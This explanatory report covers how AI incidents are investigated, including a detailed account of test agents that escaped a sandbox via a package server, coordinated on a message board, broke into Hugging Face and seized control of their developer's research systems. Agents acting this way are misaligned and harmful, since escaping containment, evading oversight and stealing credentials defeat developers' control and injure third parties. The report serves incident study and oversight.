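# How a large AI incident would be investigated, and by whom

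## What is an incident investigation, and what does it try to find out?

An incident investigation tries to establish what happened, and why, in an event that caused harm or nearly did. Airlines, hospitals, chemical plants and computer security teams have run such investigations for decades. Investigations of artificial intelligence (AI) incidents are more recent, and the need for them has grown as companies have given AI systems the means to act on their own. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Investigators of an event like that ask the same questions as investigators in other fields, but they also have a new kind of evidence, because the AI system involved often leaves a written record of its reasoning, which may or may not explain what it did.

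### What counts as an incident

Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which the use, testing or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. As of July 2025 there was no consensus definition of an incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), and much of the disagreement concerns near misses. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes both harmful events and near misses.

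*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what organisations monitor, report and investigate. Laws also set their own thresholds. A "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act requires actual harm, while California's rules also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer before anyone is hurt.

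*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a near miss by whether something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near miss. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, it usually is not, because its own safeguard worked. This rule suits an archive of harm better than it suits an investigation, because a case where the last safeguard held after several others had failed is well worth investigating.

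The most severe kind of incident is what Perset and Aranda call an AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. This report uses that as its definition of catastrophe. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses, so the same failure might be a catastrophe for a small country and only a costly disruption for a large one. A catastrophe also need not be a single event. One model may run in thousands of places at once, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm spread across many deployments is one incident or many.

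### An agent's run and the record it leaves

An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, such as a web browser or a bank account, over many steps toward a goal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes scaffolding as the ordinary program code around the model that passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. Before it acts, the model commonly produces a passage of reasoning, called its chain of thought. The transcript is the stored record of the whole run, including its inputs, reasoning, actions and results. To limit damage, developers can run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from outside systems.

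In an invented example, an online shop asks an agent to free space on its server by deleting duplicate photographs, and gives it tools to list, compare and delete files. The agent lists the files and finds two folders with matching file names. In a two-sentence chain of thought, it reasons that the second folder looks like a backup, so it is safe to remove. The agent deletes 1,900 files without comparing any of them, receives the server's confirmation, and tells the shop that the duplicates are gone. Two days later, an employee discovers that the second folder held the new season's pictures, whose file names matched the old ones because the camera had restarted its numbering from one.

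The transcript contains the shop's instruction, the file list, the two sentences of reasoning, the delete command, the confirmation and the final message. From these, an investigator can establish in minutes that the agent never used the comparison tool. But the transcript doesn't show who allowed the agent to delete files, why the shop kept no backup, or whether the same model would take the same shortcut in another shop. The two sentences of reasoning may also be incomplete, because a chain of thought need not reveal everything that drives an action. If the shop had first tested the agent on copies in a sandbox, the transcript would have been much the same, but the shop would still have all its photographs.

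### Five activities that share the same evidence

After a serious incident, several groups may examine the same transcripts and computer logs, sometimes at the same time. Their work includes at least five distinct activities with different people in charge, though the public tends to call all of it "the investigation".

| Activity | Who runs it | Main question | Standard of proof | What it produces |
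|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | The affected organisation, often with hired specialists | How do we stop this, and how far has it spread? | None fixed; responders may have to act on suspicion | Containment, preserved evidence, an after-action report |
| Post-incident review | The organisation that had the incident | What went wrong here, and what will we change? | Whatever the organisation chooses | A written account, often called a postmortem, public or private |
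| Safety investigation | Ideally a body independent of everyone involved | Which conditions contributed, and how can others avoid a repeat? | Set by the investigating body; often some form of "probable" | A report with findings, usually public |
| Regulatory enforcement | A public authority acting under a statute | Did the company break a rule, and what must it do now? | Varies with the statute and the country | Orders, fines, required corrections |
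| Criminal or civil proceedings | Prosecutors or injured parties, before a court | Who is responsible, and what do they owe? | Criminal: beyond reasonable doubt. Civil: balance of probabilities | Verdicts and sentences; damages or settlements |

Incident response comes first, and for AI it borrows heavily from computer security. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) say responders should verify that an incident has occurred, collect evidence, limit damage, find root causes and restore operations. In the invented case, they would withdraw the agent's access and stop the server from overwriting the deleted files before anyone asked why the incident had happened. Nelson and colleagues warn that a more thorough investigation may be at odds with a quick return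 to normal. They also note that responders may not follow formal chain-of-custody procedures, the documented handling that courts expect of evidence, in every incident, since most malware cases never lead to prosecution. Skipping these procedures is a sensible way to save effort on a small incident, but if the incident turns out to be large, the early evidence will already have been handled informally.

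An investigation can begin only once the incident has been detected. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of them. Preparation specific to AI is still at an early stage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies the security profession's sequence of detection, containment and recovery to AI systems that escape human control, while *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current response practices as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

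A company's own post-incident review has the best access to the facts and the least obligation to publish them. The company may not even commit to holding a review. The AI company xAI says in its safety framework that it "may perform a post-mortem" after a catastrophic event, looking at systemic factors such as safety culture that could have averted it, but does not promise to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the framework's incident procedures for this kind of noncommittal wording.

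A safety investigation aims to prevent a repeat of the accident and is usually kept separate from any decision on guilt. *Annex 13* (2024), the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules for accident inquiries, makes prevention the sole objective. Because such an inquiry punishes nobody, it can use a different standard of proof from those used in court. *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), says a condition contributed to an accident if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been milder, or another contributing condition would probably not have arisen. "Probably" here means a likelihood of more than 66 per cent, which the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* places between the civil and criminal standards.

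The 66 per cent threshold for safety findings is often no stricter than a civil court's threshold of more than 50 per cent, because the two apply to different things. Safety investigators may judge a condition by its effect on the next link in the chain, whereas inquiries into responsibility generally judge it by its direct relation to the accident. The ATSB drew this distinction in evidence recorded by the Parliament of Australia. If a chain has two independent links, each with a probability of 66 per cent, the chance that both hold is 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44 per cent. A safety report could therefore be right to include a lax approval process two steps back from the harm, and a civil court could also be right to find that the process was not proved to have caused it.

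At the inquest into a fatal 2005 air crash in Queensland, counsel for Australia's aviation regulator attacked the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's method for emphasising organisational influences (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). The coroner found no bias in the method but asked why "probably" should mean 66 per cent.

Regulators have several purposes, and these can conflict. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance on serious AI incidents names early warning for authorities, accountability for providers, timely corrective measures and transparency. Early warning depends on companies reporting quickly and candidly while the facts are still uncertain, but the prospect of being held accountable gives them a reason to delay and to be less candid.

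### Why learning and blame pull apart

The engineer who set up the shop's agent is the person most likely to know why it had permission to delete. But if the answer could cost that engineer a job or be used in a lawsuit, both the engineer and the shop's lawyers have good reason to want little said. Investigators therefore learn more when people's words cannot be used against them. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposes a confidential database for AI professionals, modeled on aviation's voluntary reporting. U.S. law provides another kind of protection by barring the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in civil actions for damages. For AI, *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting under the EU's AI Act from liability and to create independent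 investigation authorities.

People hurt in an incident have good reason to want fault assigned. A finding that several conditions contributed does not by itself entitle them to compensation. They need to show that a particular party owed them a duty and failed in it, and prosecutors need a defendant. Too wide a protection would let a company withhold from the court what it had told the safety investigators. The American rule is narrower. It bars the Board's report from a suit for damages but lets the injured prove their case from other evidence.

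A good enough record could perhaps serve both purposes. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what groups of AI agents do, meant to support both blame-free analysis and the "who-and-how-much" account that liability and insurance require. This is plausible for the AI's part in an incident, because a transcript has the same contents whoever reads it and whether or not a lawsuit is likely. But better records would only reduce the conflict, because people still decide what to log, how long to keep it and how much to explain. A company that expects every transcript to be used as evidence in court has a motive to keep fewer of them.

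### What incident databases collect

Most AI incidents get no published investigation of any of these kinds, but they may get an entry in a database. Editors of the AI Incident Database gather public documents about an event, such as news articles, court filings and regulators' notices, and attach them to one record. The record also includes a short neutral description and lists those harmed and the system's alleged developer and deployer. To decide whether to include an event, the editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The OECD runs a second collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news media.

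Such collections can reveal new kinds of risk, help test whether safeguards work, and inform insurance pricing, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. But they are a poor source for identifying causes. Atherton and McGregor say that the AI Incident Database records allegations without adjudicating them, and that an incident's title is not a finding of legal liability or technical cause. They also expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. Calculating an incident rate would also require knowing how much each system was used.

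The more serious problem is that public documents leave out important evidence. Ezell and colleagues observe that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's chain of thought, which an investigator would often need. If a newspaper reported the shop's mishap, the database entry might record that an AI agent reportedly deleted a retailer's photographs. It would not mention the unused comparison tool, because only the shop and perhaps the agent's supplier have the transcript. Further processing cannot supply the missing evidence. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify each event in the AI Incident Database and list possible causes, but its results are best treated as hypotheses because the model works from the same press reports as everyone else. Sidhu and colleagues note that collecting incident information does not in itself enable learning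 or reduce risk.

### The questions an investigation must answer

An investigator therefore has to look beyond the public account and answer five questions. The first is what happened: which action came first, what it affected, and when people found out. The second is which system did it. The investigator must first rule out a person having done the same thing by hand, then identify the model, its version, the tools attached to it and the party running it, because a brand name alone doesn't identify the system.

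Investigators have no fixed point at which to stop asking why an incident happened. The shop's agent skipped a check, but its training had made that shortcut likely, its instruction was vague, and it was allowed to delete without confirmation. Ezell and colleagues sort such causes into the system's design, the context in which it ran, and errors in how the agent understood and decided, and one incident can easily have all three.

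Investigators ask who could have prevented the incident, which is a wider question than who is to blame. The shop could have kept a backup and the supplier could have required confirmation before a mass deletion, though perhaps neither broke any law. Investigators then use these findings to work out what must change, and they have to name someone with the power to change it. "Use AI more carefully" doesn't say who should act. If the supplier is required to make its agent compare files before deleting them, an outsider can test the agent the following month.

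## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and how was it discovered?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards in its products, to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet.

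OpenAI left one deliberate opening in the sandboxes so that agents could install software from an internal package server, which could itself reach the internet. In the second week of July, agents escaped through that server and broke into Hugging Face, where they copied private code and data. Hugging Face noticed within days. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the break-in ended, although its staff had come across parts of the problem three times before the break-in began.

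### Warnings from May to July

Agents had been leaving files on the package server since April 20, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to break into the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent, whose task lacked a data file, left a note on the server asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. They could post there without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

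By May 26, some agents had also found a way onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told. Also on May 26, agents in unrelated research used other people's exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face. This happened seven weeks before Hugging Face announced that anything was wrong, though OpenAI has found no evidence linking it to the July break-in.

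OpenAI left the message board open, and on June 11 it began training a new, highly persistent model with access to the same server, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. The agents that later rebuilt the message board came from a model that had trained while the first board was in use.

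On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but the activity may have looked like normal behavior for a hacking test.

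The agents kept control of the server for another week, until their heavy traffic crashed it late on July 4. A monitoring alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the early hours of July 6, the responders had a rebuilt server running. They also blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the server software's maker. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

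At 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC), an agent reached the internet again. By that afternoon, the agents had a new message board.

### Why nobody joined the signals up

Each group at OpenAI knew only part of what had happened. The team that made the observation in May knew about the message board and the internet access. The responders in June knew about the board and had linked it to ExploitGym. The responders in July knew that someone had taken over the server, and they repaired it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response on July 5 did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

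OpenAI's own responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the finding did not reach the people who needed it before testing restarted. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened. Its technical report offers a partial explanation: new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising them can take several specialist teams. A team could competently handle a stray note from an agent as an oddity of training, suspicious network activity as a security matter, or a crash as a reliability problem, and still miss the connection between them.

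The repair also hid the most useful clue, the agents' message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report on August 26, describes the board's loss as a side effect of rebuilding the server. The old storage survived, so investigators could go back to it, but anyone who looked at the working server on July 7 would have found it clean. Someone who read the old messages first would have learned that agents were sharing ways around OpenAI's controls, and that closing one route was unlikely to stop them for long. Nelson and colleagues' warning that a thorough investigation can conflict with a quick return to normal applies here, since OpenAI resumed testing only two days after discovering that its agents had taken over a server.

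OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved these methods with hindsight. The June alert reached the right people within a day and they let the test continue, so better monitoring would not have helped unless someone was also prepared to stop the test.

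### The break-in at Hugging Face

The two companies date the start of the attack differently. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on July 27, covers July 9 to July 13. According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents first took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. OpenAI counts from July 11, when the agents got into the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service.

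On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them on the message board. At 04:38 on July 11, a Saturday, agents obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, and at 16:07 they ran their first command there. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of linked computers. By Monday they had also altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never went into released software.

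The agents ran commands on 41 of the production processes that handle datasets, and they gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, private network and internal messaging. Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed the contents of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, and some operational records of search queries. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

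The agents had far more access than they used. Although they had shown interest only in test material, Hugging Face couldn't assume that any stolen credential was harmless. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised its users to replace their own access tokens.

On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its public statement to report that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. Modal said that its platform had not been compromised.

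The number of agents became known much later. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, reports 17,613 logged actions, but the summary of its timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular. Hundreds of agents working through the same base can look like one attacker from outside. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents sent some 70,000 messages on the message board between July 7 and July 13, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives no such count, but the company confirmed the figure of 700, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked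 Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### How Hugging Face found it

Hugging Face discovered the break-in through a combination of security alerts, which it uses a language model to sort. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection only to "earlier this week." The attack had run through the weekend. One of the improvements Hugging Face announced was a system that would page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so a serious alert may have waited until Monday.

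Hugging Face closed the entry points, removed the agents' access and brought in outside forensic specialists. It also tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would normally have taken days.

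By July 16 Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to a Reuters report relayed by Paganini (2026), the FBI knew of the break-in well before OpenAI noticed anything. At that stage nobody could have told the FBI whose agents they were. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it. It suggested either a commercial model whose user had got around its restrictions or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Both explanations involved an attacker who had chosen the target, rather than a developer that had lost control of its own test. The public still did not know whose agents were responsible when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the story on July 20.

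### How two investigations became one

OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, learned of the break-in and contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask whether its own data had been affected. The enquiry did not lead either company to discover that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

The alert that led OpenAI to discover its connection to the Hugging Face break-in came at 12:03 on July 19 and concerned a different attack. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and a monitoring tool had detected unusual activity involving the package server's accounts. OpenAI says this attack played no part in the events that led to the break-in. Some of the agents involved ran on a different internal model and had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left on the server. OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the connection if its agents had not attacked its own systems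 that day.

OpenAI's responders found that the agents had been keeping files in an account on an outside storage service, which the technical report calls Organization 1. The responders preserved the files, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in to its systems.

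Shared credentials alone would not have settled the matter, because some of the Hugging Face credentials had been exposed online, where anyone could have found them. But Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account in its evidence, and those two matches are much harder to explain as coincidence. Hugging Face therefore had a lead pointing to OpenAI, though it is unclear when it found the address or whether it had recognised its significance.

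OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21. It said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems. Both claims are accurate, but OpenAI did not mention that it made its discovery six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, that it needed Hugging Face's evidence to make the connection, or that there had been earlier warnings. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff described the messages from May at the Black Hat conference on August 5. The June 27 alert appears in the technical report, published three weeks after the conference.

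Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. It was unclear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Step | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff notice the message board | First message, May 12 | Internal team's observation, around May 26 | About 2 weeks |
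| OpenAI opens a security incident over the server | Internal team's observation, around May 26 | July 5 | About 40 days |
| OpenAI takes the server offline | Security alert, June 27 | July 5 | 8 days |
| Hugging Face tells the public | First secrets taken, July 11 | July 16 | 5 days |
| OpenAI gets the alert that leads it to the break-in | First secrets taken, July 11, 04:38 | July 19, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
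| OpenAI begins stopping the test | Alert, July 19, 12:03 | July 19, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | Alert, July 19 | July 20 | About 1 day |
| OpenAI tells the public | Link made, July 20 | July 21 | 1 day |

The longest delay, about 40 days, came after OpenAI staff had seen what the agents were doing. Once the company treated the activity as a serious incident, it took only about a day to trace the connection and another to announce it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasizes inadequate monitoring, which explains the eight days in July but not the decisions in May and June.

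### Stopping the agents

Even on July 19, stopping the test took more than five hours, during which the agents did a good deal of damage. At 14:43 they were reading OpenAI's stored secrets, 956 in all, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. By 16:00 they had full control of a machine in the research cluster, and an hour later they had taken over parts of the live test that other agents were connecting to. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved one of the test's challenges in the intended way.

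By the end, agents had administrator control of the cluster that ran OpenAI's sandboxes. They had also changed its network settings, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked.

In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six programs the agents had set up, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company, cut the research environment's outside connections and removed the package server from it. It also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised, and started rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage.

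Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI had reports by July 23 that everything running on the research model's family was shut down, and it locked away the model files. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic and which the earlier shutdown had missed. An organisation that needs ten days to find every running copy of a model cannot be sure during that time that it has contained the incident. In this case the last copy seems to have done no harm.

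### Keeping the evidence

Many steps that stop an attack also destroy traces of it. Reinstalling a machine removes the intruder's files, and closing an account can remove the only record of what passed through it. Responders who copy everything first give the attacker more time, and on July 19 agents read hundreds of secrets in a few hours.

OpenAI handled this differently from case to case. On July 5 it kept the old server's storage when it took the server offline, which probably explains how it could later date individual messages from May to the minute. On July 20 it preserved the files in the Organization 1 account before having them removed from public view. Asking for their deletion would have been the quickest way to protect the credentials inside, but it might have destroyed the evidence that connected the two investigations. OpenAI does not describe copying the compromised machines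 before it wiped them, so it is hard to tell what evidence was lost. Its event table also records that several things the agents had created were deleted at 17:11 on July 19, before responders began stopping the runs. The entry does not specify whether agents or staff deleted them.

OpenAI also kept the research model. The company encrypted it, moved it to restricted storage and removed the other available copies. Deleting the model would have ensured that it could never run again, but investigators could no longer have tested how it behaves.

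While working to shut the agents out, Hugging Face's responders recovered some of the agents' logs from the base on Modal and based their technical timeline on them. These logs and the files at Organization 1 were on systems that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI. Until July 20 nobody knew that all this material belonged to a single incident, so an outside account holder cleaning up after what looked like a minor intrusion could have deleted part of it without realising that anyone else needed it.

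## Can investigators reconstruct what an AI system did?

Outside researchers could reconstruct most of what OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept the agents' transcripts and a copy of their message board. The work took three people six days at OpenAI's offices, with AI systems doing most of the reading, and it left gaps. Such a reconstruction has five steps, each of which can fail separately: establishing that an AI system was responsible, gathering its records, checking that they are complete and genuine, putting the events in order, and interpreting them.

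### Was it an AI system?

A run of technology failures in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell from outside whether AI played a part in an event. Microsoft 365 went down on November 11. Two days later, a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. On November 16 and 17, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had problems. Some people feared a cyberattack, and AI also came under scrutiny, partly because it had recently helped uncover serious flaws in widely used software. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft also said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents".

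Most of the failures probably had ordinary causes, but the explanations vary in how much an outsider could check. The FAA gave a fairly specific one. Officials said that work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a site in Arkansas had flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). Microsoft published a first report within days, and *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company traced the failure to a defect that had gone unnoticed since a July update. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug", Apple an internal update, and Marriott a technical issue. These three explanations don't establish whether AI was involved, since a person or an AI system could have written the faulty code. To find out, an investigator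 would need the company's change records, which identify who or what made the change and who approved it.

The NSA outage raises a different difficulty, which is whether it counts as an AI incident. The agency attributed it to routine maintenance, but the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Fox News that some systems had failed to restart after urgent security patching. The patches followed an alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and AI had helped to find those flaws. On Clayton's account, no AI system did anything to the NSA's network, but without AI the agency might not have been patching that week. The outage could therefore count under a test of whether the harm would have happened without AI, like the AI Incident Database's, but not under a test of whether an AI system acted, so investigators need to say which test they are using.

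A finding of "no evidence" also means little unless investigators say how thoroughly they looked. Hugging Face could not determine from its own logs whose agents had attacked it in July, and only OpenAI's transcripts could identify the individual models. Wijk and colleagues used these transcripts to attribute about 95 per cent of the agents to OpenAI's persistent research model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, though they could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

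### What investigators can reach

Once investigators know which system was involved, they are limited mainly by how much of it they can examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations into three levels on this basis. The weights in the first row are the numbers a model learned in training.

| Access | What the investigator holds | What the investigator can do | Main limit |
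|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, training data and training settings, plus the records from use | Compare the weights with an earlier version, look for hidden triggers, trace behaviour back to training examples | The methods are approximate for large models and hard for others to repeat |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, stored documents and records of tool use, but not the model's internals | Match logs against each other, trace how a harmful instruction got in, rerun the parts within reach | Cannot look inside the model |
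| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | Test the system from outside, or build a substitute model and study that | May be testing a different version from the one that caused the harm |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's supplier has white-box access and links the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm has only its own logs. It can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's library does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. These findings support a medium-confidence account of how the system was working. A regulator with black-box access can show that the assistant repeatedly behaved harmfully, but cannot tell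 whether the fault lay in the model or in the inputs people gave it. The supplier has also updated the model by the time the regulator starts work.

Of the three parties studying the incident, the developer has the best evidence, and its product is the one under suspicion. The order in which evidence disappears makes this worse. Data in the memory of the chips running the model may vanish within a single request, and the exact text the model was given is usually lost at the same time unless someone has arranged to log it. Ordinary logs last longer. The weights and training data last longest and are often the best evidence of the cause, but they normally stay with the developer. The people harmed can therefore get little of the lasting evidence, and they depend on someone having turned on logging for the rest.

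Real cases rarely fit neatly into one level. Wijk and colleagues had more access than most grey-box investigators because they could read the agents' unedited chains of thought, but they could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to that model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either, so for a time OpenAI was also working mainly from records.

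### Why a run cannot simply be replayed

Restoring the same model and giving it the same task would not reproduce the incident. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so identical instructions can lead to different actions, and small differences accumulate over a long run. If an agent makes 500 decisions and would repeat each one 99 per cent of the time in identical circumstances, the chance of a replay matching the whole run is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent.

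In practice, a rerun does not reproduce the original circumstances exactly. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the differences can include the model version, the settings, the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices), the state of the tools and documents, and any update the supplier has made since. An agent in the July attack was also reacting to messages from hundreds of other agents and to live systems at Hugging Face, which the company has since rebuilt. An investigator who reruns the task a thousand times can learn how often a model behaves in a certain way, which helps to explain an incident, but needs the records to establish what a particular agent did on July 11.

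A rerun is informative only if it uses the model involved in the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, dated record that ties an observed action to the exact model, settings and surrounding data that produced it. Without such a record, an outsider who tests a commercial model a month after an incident has to take the supplier's word that nothing important has changed.

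### Collecting the right records

OpenAI's copy of the agents' storage area, made on July 20, held about 20 million files and folders. Wijk and colleagues worked with the 1,200,597 entries that carried the label agents used for their messages. An OpenAI researcher helped them check the rest, which did not look like deliberate communication.

Agents had cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them, and about 1.05 million of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of just 5,855 files. After the researchers grouped these pieces and set aside the entries they could not classify, they had more than 70,000 messages and files. Counting raw entries would therefore have overstated the agents' conversation more than tenfold. The researchers' exact total depends on the sorting rules. The main text of their report gives about 63,000 individual messages, while the message categories in its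 appendix add up to about 70,700 entries, and another 81,751 entries fitted no category.

The transcripts took longer to assemble. OpenAI first supplied about 80 and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in. This is a reasonable way to find the attackers quickly but a poor way to discover anything new, because it returns only transcripts that resemble what the company already knows about. In the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board during the test. The two sets overlapped, so the total was about 1,300.

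The researchers had detected the weakness of the first set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, since three out of 15 is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere between about 4 and 48 per cent. OpenAI then repeated the search with about 300 attack messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated from this that the first set covered roughly 30 per cent of the attack. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its findings would have rested on less than a third of the relevant activity.

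### Measuring what is missing

For the larger set, the researchers drew another 100 messages from the period July 7 to July 13 and asked an AI system to search every transcript for the moment at which an agent had written each one. Their appendix gives these results:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
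| Found the agent, but a system reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that had probably written a program that posted the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101. The accompanying text lists 93 exact matches and six partial ones, which would leave one message without an author, so the table probably includes one message too many. The error makes little difference to the result.

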